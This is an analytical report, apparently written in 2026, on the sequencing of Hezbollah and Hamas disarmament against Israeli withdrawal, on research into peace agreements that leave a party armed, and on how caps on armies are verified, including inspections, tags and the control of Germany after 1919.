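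Israel meanwhile continued to demolish buildings. *Lebanon's pilot zone plan* (Schaer and Hawila, 2026) reports that Katz told Israeli television the army had destroyed 24 villages and 15,000 to 20,000 houses in southern Lebanon. The demolitions affect the sequencing too. Troops can return to a village they have left, but withdrawal does not restore people's houses, so each demolition makes Israel's side of the bargain worth less to the Lebanese.

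Israel's main complaint is that the Lebanese army will not look inside the houses that remain. Hezbollah has long kept weapons in private homes, which Lebanon's constitution makes inviolable except in cases "prescribed by law". Hanin Ghaddar and Majd Harb review that law in The Washington Institute's *Making Lebanon's Pilot Zones Work at the Tampa Talks and Beyond*. A search normally needs the public prosecutor's prior approval and must take place between 5 a.m. and 8 p.m. If a search breaks these rules, a court may throw out the results and the officers could face prosecution. Ghaddar and Harb conclude that the authorities could search legally and are choosing not to.

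Harb is a Lebanese lawyer who has sued Hezbollah, so he is hardly neutral, but the legal point seems sound. A government that has outlawed Hezbollah's military activities could ask its prosecutors for warrants. But warrants suit a tip about one house better than a sweep of a whole village, and an officer who fears prosecution has good reason not to enter a home. Soldiers who force their way into a family's home may also face a crowd of neighbours, even with a warrant.

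### The missing verifier

The framework depends on a third party to say when a zone is clear, but nobody had filled that role by the autumn. In early October, American officials described a committee that would check the removal of Hezbollah's weapons and Israel's withdrawals, according to Naharnet's *Tampa talks to focus on 'verifiable security arrangements'* (2026). They hoped to settle its membership when the two armies met at US Central Command in Tampa, Florida, on 20 October.

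Expectations were low. Israel's election was a week away, and a senior Lebanese official said that Washington had imposed the round to show that negotiations were still going on, according to Ben Ari (2026), in *Israel, Lebanon hold US-mediated military talks as tensions mount over Hezbollah disarmament*. The talks produced no agreement and no date for another round. An unnamed American source gave the Jordanian news site Khaberni an account of the disputes:

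- The Americans discussed Britain, Italy, Germany and Jordan as possible members. Israel reportedly objected to Turkey and Pakistan.
- Israel wanted to take part in the monitoring itself. Lebanon refused to give it any direct power to watch Lebanese troops.
- The sides did not agree on whether monitors could enter military sites and depots.
- They also did not agree on whether the monitors would check Israel's withdrawal and an end to its attacks, as well as Hezbollah's disarmament.

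The last of these matters most for sequencing. A committee that inspects only cellars could find Lebanon in breach of the framework but not Israel. One that also records air strikes and troop positions would give Lebanon something to show for its own compliance. Tehran Times' *Israel brings talks with Lebanon to a standstill by refusing to withdraw* cites a report by The New Arab that Lebanon was still demanding reciprocal steps. Tehran Times is an Iranian outlet and blames Israel in its headline, but the American source gives a similar account of Lebanon's demands.

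At the start of December, Israel proposed that private security companies do the monitoring in south Lebanon. Yeni Şafak's *Israel wants private firms to monitor south Lebanon, Haaretz says* (2026) reports that Israel feared foreign governments would use a place in an international mission to influence events there. According to Shehadeh's *Beyond military deployment* (2026), Israel's precedent is the observers who monitor its peace with Egypt in the Sinai. In July, Matthew Levitt had used the Sinai to argue instead for an American-led verifier, in The Washington Institute's *Operationalizing the Trilateral Framework Agreement*. Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, says that any force in the south needs the Security Council's authorisation.

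Time is short because the UN peacekeepers who have been in southern Lebanon since 1978 lose their mandate on 31 December 2026 and must then leave within a year. France is drafting a proposal to let them keep monitoring violations while they withdraw. Israel's position could also change. In early December Benjamin Netanyahu was still trying to form a unity government, but his rival Gadi Eisenkot looked closer to replacing him.

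### Gaza: the hostages went first

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. The ceasefire of October 2025 split the bargain that ended the war into two stages. In the first, Hamas released the last 20 living hostages within days, while Israel freed nearly 2,000 prisoners and detainees and pulled its troops back to a line that left it holding more than half of Gaza. The plan left disarmament, an international force and further withdrawal for later.

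Resolution 2803, which the Security Council passed in November 2025, endorsed the plan and authorised the International Stabilization Force, whose tasks include helping to demilitarise Gaza and ensuring that armed groups give up their weapons permanently. Israel is to withdraw as the force takes control, according to milestones and timeframes tied to demilitarisation. Israel's army, the force, the United States and the other guarantors are to agree on these without Hamas. Israel may keep a security perimeter until it considers Gaza safe from a renewed threat.

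Hamas had accepted the hostage exchange without promising to disarm. In December 2025 Bassem Naim, a senior Hamas official, said the group could discuss freezing or storing its weapons during a long truce. Such an arrangement would resemble Nepal's storage containers but fall well short of what the resolution demands. In March 2026 Hamas rejected a proposal that it give up its tunnels, rockets, explosives and assault rifles before any Israeli withdrawal, the Los Angeles Times reported.

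A 15-point roadmap followed in July 2026. It set out a sequence for Hamas to hand over its weapons, but the sides disagreed about who had to act first. On 18 November Katz repeated that Israel would stay in Gaza until Hamas had disarmed, according to Shafaq News' *Israel ties withdrawal to Hezbollah, Hamas disarmament* (2026).

The force was meant to solve the problem by replacing Israeli troops with soldiers whom Hamas had less reason to fear. In late June, more than seven months after the Security Council authorised it, it had still not deployed. Governments that might contribute troops risk having to fight Hamas if they send them before it disarms, but if they wait, nobody is there to protect people who give up their guns.

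Releasing the hostages was a concession Hamas could not reverse. In return, it got the release of prisoners and an end to the full-scale war, but Israel did not complete its withdrawal, and Israeli attacks killed more than 1,000 people in Gaza between the start of the ceasefire and June 2026, according to the territory's health authorities. Hamas's leaders probably concluded that they should not give up their remaining leverage in return for a promise of later steps. Israelis can conclude that they should not withdraw further before Hamas disarms, because Hamas kept its weapons after Israel had stopped most of the fighting and withdrawn from almost half of the territory.

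Commentators told the Los Angeles Times that Hamas is promoting Northern Ireland as a model because the IRA disarmed seven years after the peace agreement. The comparison omits the conditions that made the delay tolerable, including Sinn Féin's stake in the regional government and outside inspections of IRA arms dumps. Hamas has offered to discuss storing its weapons, but no one has inspected its tunnels on behalf of both sides.

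### Is political will the obstacle?

Assaf Orion, a retired Israeli general who once headed his army's strategic planning division, thinks the argument about verification is beside the point. In *Lebanon's Framework Is Stuck in Neutral* (The Washington Institute, November 2026), he notes that nobody had certified any pilot zones after four months. He blames an absence of political will rather than the Lebanese army's abilities, a lack of foreign aid or the missing verifier. In his account, Beirut promised to dismantle Hezbollah but has preferred to avoid a conflict with it. Meanwhile, Hezbollah is using the return of displaced civilians to re-establish itself in the south.

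The pilot villages are Orion's best evidence. Israel had few or no troops there, so Lebanon did not have to wait for a withdrawal before searching. Yet Ghaddar and Harb say the army has made no effort there to take control of Hezbollah's weapons. That is probably too strong, since Orion himself mentions that the army soon reported seizing some. But the army did not carry out the house searches that the clearance step plainly requires. Israel's withdrawals in 2000 and 2006 also count against the idea that Hezbollah would disarm if Israel left.

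But many Lebanese argue that Israel's continued attacks and occupation remove the reason to disarm. In Arab News' *Lebanon caught in crossfire of Hezbollah disarmament and Israeli occupation*, Mohanad Hage Ali of the Carnegie research institute argues that Lebanon's Shia community needs a timeline or a series of steps for Israel's withdrawal if it is to escape Hezbollah's grip, and that nobody is offering one. His argument is about Hezbollah's supporters more than its commanders. A family whose village is under occupation has little reason to want the only armed group that fights Israel to disband, and Lebanese soldiers will find it harder to search homes in places where most people feel that way.

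Air strikes, shelling and demolitions continued after the framework, which was supposed to end the conflict, but the death toll rose much more slowly. Lebanese authorities had counted more than 4,250 deaths by the end of June and 4,390 by 5 November, an increase of roughly 140 in four months. Some of these people may have died before the framework and been found later. Israel says it is hitting a group that is rearming, and in November it reported a strike against an attempt to restart missile production in the Bekaa Valley. Netanyahu reads the framework as letting Israel act against emerging threats.

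Katz's statements make it harder to blame Beirut alone. In November he said that Israel would not leave its positions in Lebanon, Syria or Gaza until Hezbollah and Hamas had disarmed and threats from Syria were gone. He may have meant that each withdrawal depends on the threat in that place, but if his statement is taken literally, a Lebanese government that completely disarmed Hezbollah would still have to wait for Hamas to disarm. Michael Young, of Carnegie's Beirut centre, goes further and says that Israel pushed for the agreement "knowing it wouldn't work", because Israel gains whether Lebanon's army succeeds or ends up in a civil conflict. Israel's public statements are consistent with this claim about its motives but don't prove it.

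Orion's distinction between will and capability is also less clear than it looks. Hezbollah is better equipped than the Lebanese army, and its leaders have warned of civil war if the state tries to disarm it by force. The army recruits from every sect and split along sectarian lines in 1976 and 1984. A commander who refuses to attack Hezbollah may lack the will, but he may also have judged correctly that a third of his soldiers would go home. Neither more American equipment nor a more determined government in Beirut would do much to prevent that.

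Orion is right that a verifier would not have removed weapons from any cellars, since the army can search a house whether or not Jordan and Italy have agreed to watch. But he underrates the purpose of verification in a deal of this kind. At present, Israel decides whether Lebanon has met Israel's condition, so a Lebanese officer who risks a confrontation over one village cannot know whether it will bring an Israeli withdrawal from the next. A verifier accepted by both governments would also show which of them was unwilling to act. Israel would clearly be at fault if it still refused to discuss Khiam after inspectors certified Froun, as Lebanon would be if they found rockets in Froun that the army had left alone. Each government may have reasons to prefer that nobody finds out, which could be part of why they have not agreed on a verifier.

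## Are these settlements less durable than ones that disarm everyone?

Israel wants Hezbollah and Hamas to disarm first because it expects any settlement that leaves them armed to fail. It is not known whether such settlements fail more often in general. Researchers have compared hundreds of peace agreements, but mostly by their written terms, and no dataset isolates the effect of the troops and weapons a side keeps. The evidence is better on related matters, such as outside guarantees, merged armies, and clauses on disarmament, demobilization and reintegration.

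Most peace agreements do not disarm everyone, even on paper. Palik (2025), in *Costly Concessions*, examined 292 agreements from 1975 to 2021 and found all three parts of disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) in only 78. Palik, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2025), in *Disarmament, demobilization, and reintegration in peace agreements (1975–2021)*, found at least one part in 47 percent. Agreements with no DDR provisions did not all let everyone keep their weapons, because a peace process can produce several agreements and deal with weapons in only one, as Nepal's did. Even a full DDR package doesn't ensure full disarmament. PRIO's *DISARM* project, which produced this dataset, reports that disarmament rarely collects every weapon.

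### Guarantees, merged armies and DDR clauses

Third-party guarantees were the strongest predictor of success in Walter's study of 41 civil wars from 1940 to 1990. She counted a settlement as a success if it left the opposition intact as a bargaining party and ended the war for at least five years. All six settlements with a guarantee met this test, while only two of the 35 wars without one ended in a lasting settlement. The correlation with success was 0.84 for guarantees and 0.38 for a military stalemate, the next best predictor.

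The gap between wars with and without a guarantee is smaller than it looks, because in 24 of the 35 wars without one, the sides never held serious talks and so had no settlement that could have lasted. Among the 17 wars with serious talks, settlements lasted in all six with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without. Walter explains in a footnote that she counted massive foreign ground forces as a guarantee if they brought peace. Under that rule, the two cases with the largest forces, both in Lebanon, could hardly have counted as failures. The other four guarantees also held, but four cases are a small sample.

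Studies disagree on whether military power-sharing helps peace last. *Failure of Peace and the Disarmament, Demobilisation and Reintegration (DDR)* (González Peña, 2021) reviews the earlier research. Hoddie and Hartzell studied 16 peace processes from 1980 to 1996 and found a strong link between carrying out military power-sharing and keeping the peace. DeRouen and colleagues also found that such terms make peace last longer. Glassmyer and Sambanis, however, studied 138 processes from 1945 to 1999 and found that integrating rebels into the army had no significant effect. Two studies from 2016, by Haer and Böhmelt and by Krebs and Licklider, found no effect from military integration or DDR.

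Some of the disagreement may come from the difference between signing terms and carrying them out. Bell and colleagues report that Jarstad and Nilsson found the parties fully carried out only a third of military power-sharing terms. According to Maekawa and colleagues, Jarstad and Nilsson also found that peace lasted longer where the parties carried out demanding military and territorial terms. But a failing peace may itself keep the parties from carrying out terms, since a commander who expects to fight again will keep his troops out of the new army.

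González Peña's study covers 102 peace processes from 1975 to 2012. She checked whether the government and the same rebel group were at peace two and five years after signing. Peace was more likely when the process included terms on disarmament, demobilization and reintegration, especially reintegration. If this holds up, finding fighters a place in civilian life or in the army may matter more than collecting their guns.

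Kumek, Duran and Çiçek followed agreements for longer in *Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict*, published in July 2026. They compared 34 comprehensive agreements signed between 1989 and 2012, half of which failed. For each agreement, they counted how many of the 15 years after signing had armed conflict that killed at least 25 people. They then looked for combinations of conditions associated with success, instead of estimating each condition's average effect.

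No single condition was necessary for success. Power-sharing and international assistance together were not enough, as in Cambodia after 1991, Angola after 1994 and Sierra Leone after 1996. Agreements with power-sharing did better when the parties carried out most of the terms and had either outside help or a broad programme of reform. This finding is sensible, but the method doesn't separate successes from failures very well, because the five combinations of conditions that Kumek and colleagues found cover all 17 successes but also eight of the 17 failures.

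### Problems with the comparison

Armed groups that keep their weapons are often the strongest, whom nobody could force to disarm, or the least trusting. If their settlements break down more often, this may be because they and their enemies were likely to fight again under any terms. Selection bias can also make these settlements look more durable, since a government may leave a strong group alone out of fear, as Myanmar's army probably did with the Wa.

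Outside help isn't assigned at random either. Maekawa and colleagues cite strong evidence that UN missions tend to go to severe conflicts, which makes them look less useful than they are. An earlier study by Joshi and colleagues had found that UN peacekeeping was associated with worse implementation of peace agreements. After accounting for the risks that attract a mission, Maekawa and colleagues found that larger missions were associated with better implementation between 1989 and 2010. In Walter's cases, the strongest guarantees tended to go to less bloody wars, which may make them look more useful than they are.

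The same difficulty affects research on DDR. Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis (2010), in *Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration Programs*, complained that studies typically credit a programme with peace whenever no new war follows it. No study at that time had isolated the programmes' effect. Kaplan (2024), in *Reintegration Around the World*, has since gathered data on 149 programmes in 54 countries from 1953 to 2020. He found significant re-recruitment into armed groups in 23 programmes, or 15 percent, but could not yet compare this rate with places that had no programme. Some re-recruitment may also have gone unrecorded, because only 49 of the programmes had a formal evaluation.

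Most datasets record what an agreement's clauses say, not whether fighters gave up their weapons. González Peña notes that El Salvador's FMLN rebels agreed to disarm in 1992 but hid a significant stock of weapons because they did not trust the government. A dataset of clauses would count this as disarmament, and Kumek and colleagues count the agreement as a success. They treat DDR as one of 16 items in a score for reform, alongside education and the media, so the score is of little use for finding out who kept weapons. Counting clauses can also mislead about politics. The Good Friday Agreement set up a power-sharing government but gets a low score for power-sharing, because the scale counts how many kinds of power (political, economic and military) the sides share.

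Results also depend on how long researchers follow each settlement. Under Walter's five-year test, Sudan's 1972 agreement counts as a success, although it collapsed after 11 years. Lebanon's 1976 agreement also counts as a success, although the country needed another agreement in 1989 to end its civil war. Even a 15-year test would miss the fighting in Mozambique that began in 2013, 21 years after the peace accord.

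Studies also differ on whose fighting counts as a failure of the agreement. Kumek and colleagues consider Sudan's 2005 agreement one of the clearest failures, presumably because of the wars in Darfur and South Kordofan, although the war between north and south did not resume on its old scale. González Peña's measure has the opposite weakness of counting too little fighting, because it follows only the rebel group that signed. Bell and colleagues report that the 2005 agreement recognised two armed groups when more than 24 existed, and that the others then stepped up their violence to win places in the national army. González Peña's measure would miss this violence, even though the agreement helped to cause it.

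### Can demanding disarmament prevent peace?

Jamie Levin, who studies disarmament in civil wars, argues that insisting on rapid and complete disarmament often holds up peace talks. In Good Authority's *For Colombia's peace process, disarmament was a sticking point* (2016), he describes how the Colombian government and the FARC rebels made progress on land, war crimes and elections but then stalled for six months over weapons. The government wanted the FARC to disarm quickly but at first offered no robust security guarantees. The political killings of at least six left-wing activists in the preceding months are unlikely to have reassured the rebels.

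The talks progressed again when the government accepted a phased plan. The FARC would gather in dozens of zones free from government interference and would not begin to hand over its weapons until 180 days after voters had approved a final accord. The government still required disarmament but allowed more time for it, so Colombia is better evidence against rushing disarmament than against requiring it.

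Levin also doubts that demanding disarmament achieves much when a group does sign. Undefeated rebels seldom disarm voluntarily, and they often cheat where peacekeepers are weak, because they trust their weapons more than a guarantor. According to Maekawa and colleagues, Fearon went further in 2004 by questioning whether rebels have to disarm at all for a civil war to end.

These settlements are usually said to be less durable, because a party that keeps its weapons can return to war more easily. In Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis's account of the theory, a group with fewer small arms cannot remobilise as quickly, and demobilisation cuts the ties between fighters and their commanders. Angola in 1992 fits this theory well, since UNITA still had most of its army in camps when it lost the election. However, collecting guns may matter less than dissolving units, because a group with money can buy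 new guns faster than it can rebuild a chain of command.

Levin and his critics could both be right. Suppose that in 100 hypothetical negotiations, a mediator who demands full disarmament gets 40 agreements, of which 80 percent, or 32, last. In another 100, a mediator who lets groups keep some weapons gets 70 agreements, of which 60 percent, or 42, last. A study of signed agreements would find that disarmament is associated with more durable peace, even though demanding it led to ten fewer lasting settlements. If the softer terms had produced only 50 agreements, with the same 60 percent lasting, there would have been 30 lasting settlements, and demanding full disarmament would have been the better policy. Settling the argument therefore requires data on failed talks, which datasets of signed agreements exclude.

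### Seven agreements that left a side armed

At least seven of the 34 agreements that Kumek and colleagues compared left a party with a substantial armed force, openly or in secret. Their scores for peace run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.

| Agreement | What a party kept | Score for peace |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1989 | Hezbollah's weapons | 0.47 |
| Mozambique, 1992 | RENAMO's armed guard and hidden weapons | 0.96 |
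| Angola, 1994 | UNITA's hidden army and strongholds | 0.25 |
| Bosnia, 1995 | Separate armies for both constituent units | 0.96 |
| Northern Ireland, 1998 | The IRA's arsenal, until 2005 | 0.96 |
| Sudan, 2005 | The southern army | 0.06 |
| Nepal, 2006 | The Maoists' stored weapons and army in camps | 0.96 |

Four of the seven count as successes, compared with 13 of the other 27. Leaving a side armed made no visible difference on this very rough test. The cases are well known, not randomly sampled, and some of the other 27 agreements, such as El Salvador's, also left a party with weapons. With seven cases, only an enormous effect would be detectable. The size of the force doesn't explain the scores either, since Bosnia and southern Sudan both kept complete armies and scored at opposite ends of the scale.

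Walter's cases suggest that outside help may explain part of the difference. Agreements that let the sides keep more strength held with weaker outside guarantees. Sudan's southern rebels had little more than the Ethiopian emperor's promise as a guarantee in 1972, but the agreement reserved half of the army's southern command for southerners. Lebanon's 1958 agreement offered the factions only a shared cabinet, and it took 14,000 American troops to back it. Zimbabwe's 1979 settlement fell in between. White Rhodesians kept control of the air force, many of the guerrillas gathered near friendly borders, and Britain arranged for 1,200 Commonwealth troops. Retained strength may therefore partly substitute for a guarantor, although a pattern in six cases could easily be chance.

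Ceasefires allow another indirect comparison, because both sides normally keep their weapons. *Muddying the Waters* (Braithwaite and Butcher, 2023) examines civil war ceasefires in African states between 1990 and 2015. These broke down sooner when the government faced more opposition organisations, and when those organisations were more ideologically divided and less centralised. Settlements that leave everyone armed can therefore differ greatly in how long they last, for reasons that have little to do with the weapons.

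A dataset that Sharif introduced in *Why do Armed Groups Return to War after Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration?* (2026) may offer the best chance of a direct answer. It covers 83 DDR programmes from 1980 to 2020 and scores how fully each one carried out disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration. Researchers could use it to test whether incomplete disarmament is more dangerous than complete disarmament. But it excludes groups that never entered a programme, such as Hezbollah and the Wa.

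To isolate the effect of retained forces, researchers would need yearly records of each side's troops, weapons and commanders, including for groups like these. Until such records exist, there is no firm statistical support for claims that a retained force shortens or prolongs a peace.

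## How can a cap on a permitted army be verified and enforced?

Some agreements oblige the parties to keep records of their own troops and weapons, because a cap on an army means little without them. Inspectors can prove a breach of a ban by finding a single weapon, but they need a full count to prove a breach of a cap. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, point out that a ban also ends the training, testing and repair work that could otherwise conceal extra weapons.

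A party can also move its weapons between inspections. Suppose inspectors find 30 missiles at one base in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. If the limit is 100, they can't tell whether the party has 120 missiles or has moved the same 50 from base to base. Visiting every base on the same day would prevent double counting, but it would take many inspectors and show the other side where all the missiles were at the same time.

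### Declaring, notifying and inspecting

Usually, the party counts its own weapons and inspectors check the count. The party first submits a *baseline declaration*, which lists every weapon covered by the cap by type and location on a given day. Inspectors visit the sites to confirm the list. After that, the party must notify the other side whenever it moves, builds or destroys a weapon, and inspectors arrive at short notice to compare a site with its entry. If they find 43 tanks where the list has 40, the party has broken the reporting rules, even if its total is well below the ceiling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States and Russia combined data exchanges, notifications and inspections in this way in their START treaty on nuclear weapons, and also used their own satellites.

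Counting rules define which troops and weapons fall under the cap. Negotiators have to agree whether a tank in a repair shop counts, and whether a border guard with an automatic rifle is a soldier. These rules matter because a party can often keep a larger army than the cap allows by reclassifying part of it.

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so they choose some at random. Suppose a party declares 200 sites and hides extra weapons at four of them. If inspectors visit 20 sites, the probability that they miss all four hiding places is 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197, or about 65 percent, so they have about a 35 percent chance of visiting at least one. If they visit 100 sites, that chance rises to about 94 percent.

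| Sites visited at random | Weapons at 4 of 200 sites | Weapons at 1 of 200 sites | Weapons at 4 of 2,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 94% | 50% | 19% |

A party that knows these odds may put all its extra weapons in one place, which cuts the inspectors' chance of success with 20 visits to 10 percent. But it then loses all of those weapons if inspectors find the place, and satellites and neighbours can notice a large store more easily. The figures also assume that inspectors recognise illegal weapons whenever they visit the right site. If they overlook them half the time, 20 visits to the original 200 sites have only a 19 percent chance of success. However, inspectors who overlook nothing and draw a fresh 20 sites each year have an 88 percent chance of success within five years, provided the weapons stay where they are.

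If the hiding places are not on the declared list, inspectors who may visit only declared sites will never find them, even if they visit all 200. Inspectors who may go anywhere have to consider every barn and warehouse that could hold a tank. The last column of the table assumes 2,000 such places, and even 100 visits then have only a 19 percent chance of finding any of the hiding places. Random visits are therefore a good way to check a declaration, but to find what a party left out of it, inspectors need satellite pictures, informers or luck, as the UN did in Nepal.

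### Tags

Fetter and Garwin propose tagging permitted weapons to give a ceiling some of the advantages of a ban. The other side makes exactly as many tags as there are permitted weapons, and the owner fixes one to each. Any weapon without a tag is then illegal, so an inspector who finds one can prove a violation without counting the rest. They calculate that if a party hid 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area, inspectors who searched 1 percent of the area four times a year, with a 20 percent chance of spotting each missile in the part they searched, would have an 80 percent chance of finding one within two years. The number of missiles the treaty allows does not affect this result.

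The tag has to be impossible to copy or to move secretly from one weapon to another. A tag on a tank's fender would be useless, because mechanics could unbolt the fender and use it to pass one tank after another through a checkpoint. Fetter and Garwin suggest the turret, which is valuable and hard to remove. For soldiers, they suggest identity cards made by the other side, on which each soldier would have to register a thumbprint within two or three days. In a crisis, soldiers might also have their foreheads marked with ink that couldn't be washed off for a while. Soldiers can take off their uniforms, so a headcount needs some way to identify them, but it is hard to imagine an army agreeing to the ink.

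Tags matter most when a treaty covers many weapons. When Fetter and Garwin returned to the subject in *Tags* (1990), the planned treaty on conventional forces in Europe was expected to cover more than 140,000 weapons in 21 countries. The New START treaty of 2010 gave each missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, a simple form of tag.

Tags cannot reveal a weapon that stays hidden in a cellar. Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016) say in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* that there is "no silver bullet" for undeclared items. But tags can keep hidden weapons out of the bases, workshops and exercises that inspectors visit, so the party has to build a second, secret system to maintain them and train their crews. This is expensive and requires more people to know the secret. It is less of an obstacle to hiding rifles, which need little maintenance, than to hiding missiles.

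Fetter and Garwin also expect that inspectors would rarely find an untagged weapon. A party with something to hide would delay the visit or refuse it, and the other side would have to decide how seriously to take the refusal. Tags could make that decision harder, because the world might come to accept only an untagged weapon as proof of a violation.

### What inspectors learn besides the number

An enemy could use a complete list of an army's weapons and their locations to target them. A tag that broadcast its position would make counting easy, but the other side could use the signal to guide a missile. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories and Princeton, addresses similar worries about nuclear warheads by proposing that the tag be kept separate from the weapon. Inspectors would arrive at short notice and check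 that tags and warheads matched.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that the risk of inspectors learning how to defeat a party has prevented more arms agreements than mistrust has. In their view, mistrust alone need not prevent a deal, since a party can let inspectors look until the other side is satisfied.

Their model has one side that could secretly arm and another that watches it. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ, and the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. Arming costs k. G is how much better off the arming side would be with the new weapons than it would be under punishment. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, which is also the most the watcher can offer as a reward for good behaviour, and δ is the weight both give to the next period. Cheating in secret doesn't pay if

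δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented numbers, let δ = 0.9, k = 0.1, S = 1 and G = 5. If arming has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the watcher needs at least a 32 percent chance of catching an attempt. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the watcher needs at least an 86 percent chance. Inspections that suffice against slow cheating can therefore be far too weak against fast cheating.

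The formula also qualifies the usual claim that bans are easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman note that an agreement limiting a state to 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none, because a few extra weapons matter less to a state that already has 100. The other side needs to find a violation of a ban sooner, although such a violation is easier to prove.

A deal requires a minimum level of openness, but there is also a maximum, because the inspecting side may learn from each additional inspection where the other side is weak. Beyond that maximum, the inspecting side does better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection works, and the two sides go on arming although both would prefer a limit.

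The records of the years between the world wars support this argument. Britain refused to accept inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed its low stocks, the "bareness of the cupboard" as a First Lord of the Admiralty called it. France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. But the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspections.

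Negotiators can sometimes narrow the conflict by designing better inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors could visit any missile site at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed only narrower access. A sensor at a missile factory's gate showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whose colleagues concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken their army. This fits the argument of Vaynman's later book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that political uncertainty such as a change of leaders can open the way to arms control.

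Another solution is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the limit has been kept. Fetter and Garwin imagine a neutral judge who holds the secret list and answers yes or no to questions such as whether tank number 1197 may be in zone 11. Both sides must trust the judge, which is difficult for the same reasons that a verifier for southern Lebanon is hard to find.

The Allies repeatedly caught Germany cheating in the 1920s and in the end did nothing, whereas Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a state will respond once it catches the other side cheating.

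### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 volunteers. The Allies had first considered 400,000. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, explains the lower figure as part of a bargain in which Britain got an end to German conscription and France got a smaller German army. The treaty also fixed the number of divisions at ten, so that Germany couldn't use its 100,000 men as the officers and sergeants of a much larger force. It abolished the General Staff and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas.

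An Allied control commission could go anywhere in Germany as often as it liked, and Germany paid for it. Its staff of about 400 officers and 1,000 others carried out 33,381 inspections over a total of 39 and a half months, or nearly 30 a day. Separate branches dealt with troops, weapons and fortifications. The German government had to destroy the surplus weapons while the Allies watched. By the spring of 1922, according to New York Times figures quoted by Tanner, Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

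Nobody knew what share of Germany's weapons these numbers represented, because the commission never had a baseline. By the time the treaty came into force, the German army had sent most of its soldiers home and disposed of many weapons without Allied supervision. The two sides argued for years about how many weapons it had disposed of. The treaty also did not define war material, so inspectors had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles counted.

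German officials and factory owners often obstructed the inspectors, who found 600 hidden gun barrels at one plant in Saxony. The commission paid informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of what they helped it find. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations. That is hard to believe in a country of about 60 million people, but even a small fraction of that number would have helped it find undeclared sites.

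Germany evaded the treaty mainly in ways other than exceeding the army's limit of 100,000 men. The commission's final report stayed secret until a Belgian senator had parts of it published in November 1933. According to a news report of the time, *Germany's Obligations*, the commission had found that the army was recruited and organised as the treaty required, but that its regulations suited the army of a great power. It had also found hidden weapons, militarised police and young men training with the army. The senator chose the extracts and was arguing that Germany had never disarmed, yet they still included the finding that recruitment complied with the treaty.

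The other evasions were in areas the treaty left open or the inspectors couldn't reach. Marshal Foch, the French commander, had wanted the treaty to control Germany's military budget, but it did not, and Germany spent heavily on research. The treaty capped armoured warships at 10,000 tons, and German engineers designed unusually fast and powerful ships within that limit. The German army also tested tanks, aircraft and poison gas in the Soviet Union. The generals hid the extent of these tests from their own government, and the commission, which could inspect only Germany, could not find hard evidence of them.

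The Allies could enforce the treaty when they agreed with each other. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and disarmament sped up at once. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over a separate dispute, Germany's overdue reparations. This was the Allies' heaviest penalty, and Germans responded with passive resistance that stopped most inspections for almost two years.

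France and Britain also disagreed about how to respond to violations. France wanted to occupy territory as punishment, while Britain preferred negotiation and suspected France of wanting to cripple Germany. France held four of the nine votes on the commission until 1923, when the Allies replaced majority voting with unanimity. Britain could then block any inspection it thought excessive, and the commission's work slowed.

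In a general inspection in 1924–25, inspectors made more than 2,000 visits over five months and concluded that Germany had complied with about 95 percent of the terms. The remaining 5 percent included a General Staff that still existed under other names and factories that could still make weapons. The Allies responded by delaying their withdrawal from part of the Rhineland. The percentage of terms met is a poor measure of danger because some violations, such as keeping a general staff, matter more than keeping many rifles.

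By late 1925 the Allies wanted Germany as a partner. Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties and joined the League of Nations in September 1926. Brigadier Morgan, a British member of the commission, later wrote that the Allies ended the inspections in exchange for Locarno. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on the secret work in the Soviet Union, and a German member of parliament soon raised it in public. The Allies still withdrew the commission on 31 January 1927 (U.S. State Department, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*). Tanner thinks they feared a German–Soviet alliance more than the violations. The League kept a right to investigate, but its experts could not inspect sites.

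The contribution of these violations to Germany's strength in 1939 is disputed. Tanner calculates that even if Germany had called up every man it had trained illegally, it would have had fewer soldiers than France had on active service, and no heavy weapons. He thinks the research and testing mattered more, because they let German industry keep up with new weapons it was not allowed to own. On that view, the cap on troops worked for about a decade, but left Germany able to rearm quickly once a government chose to do so openly.

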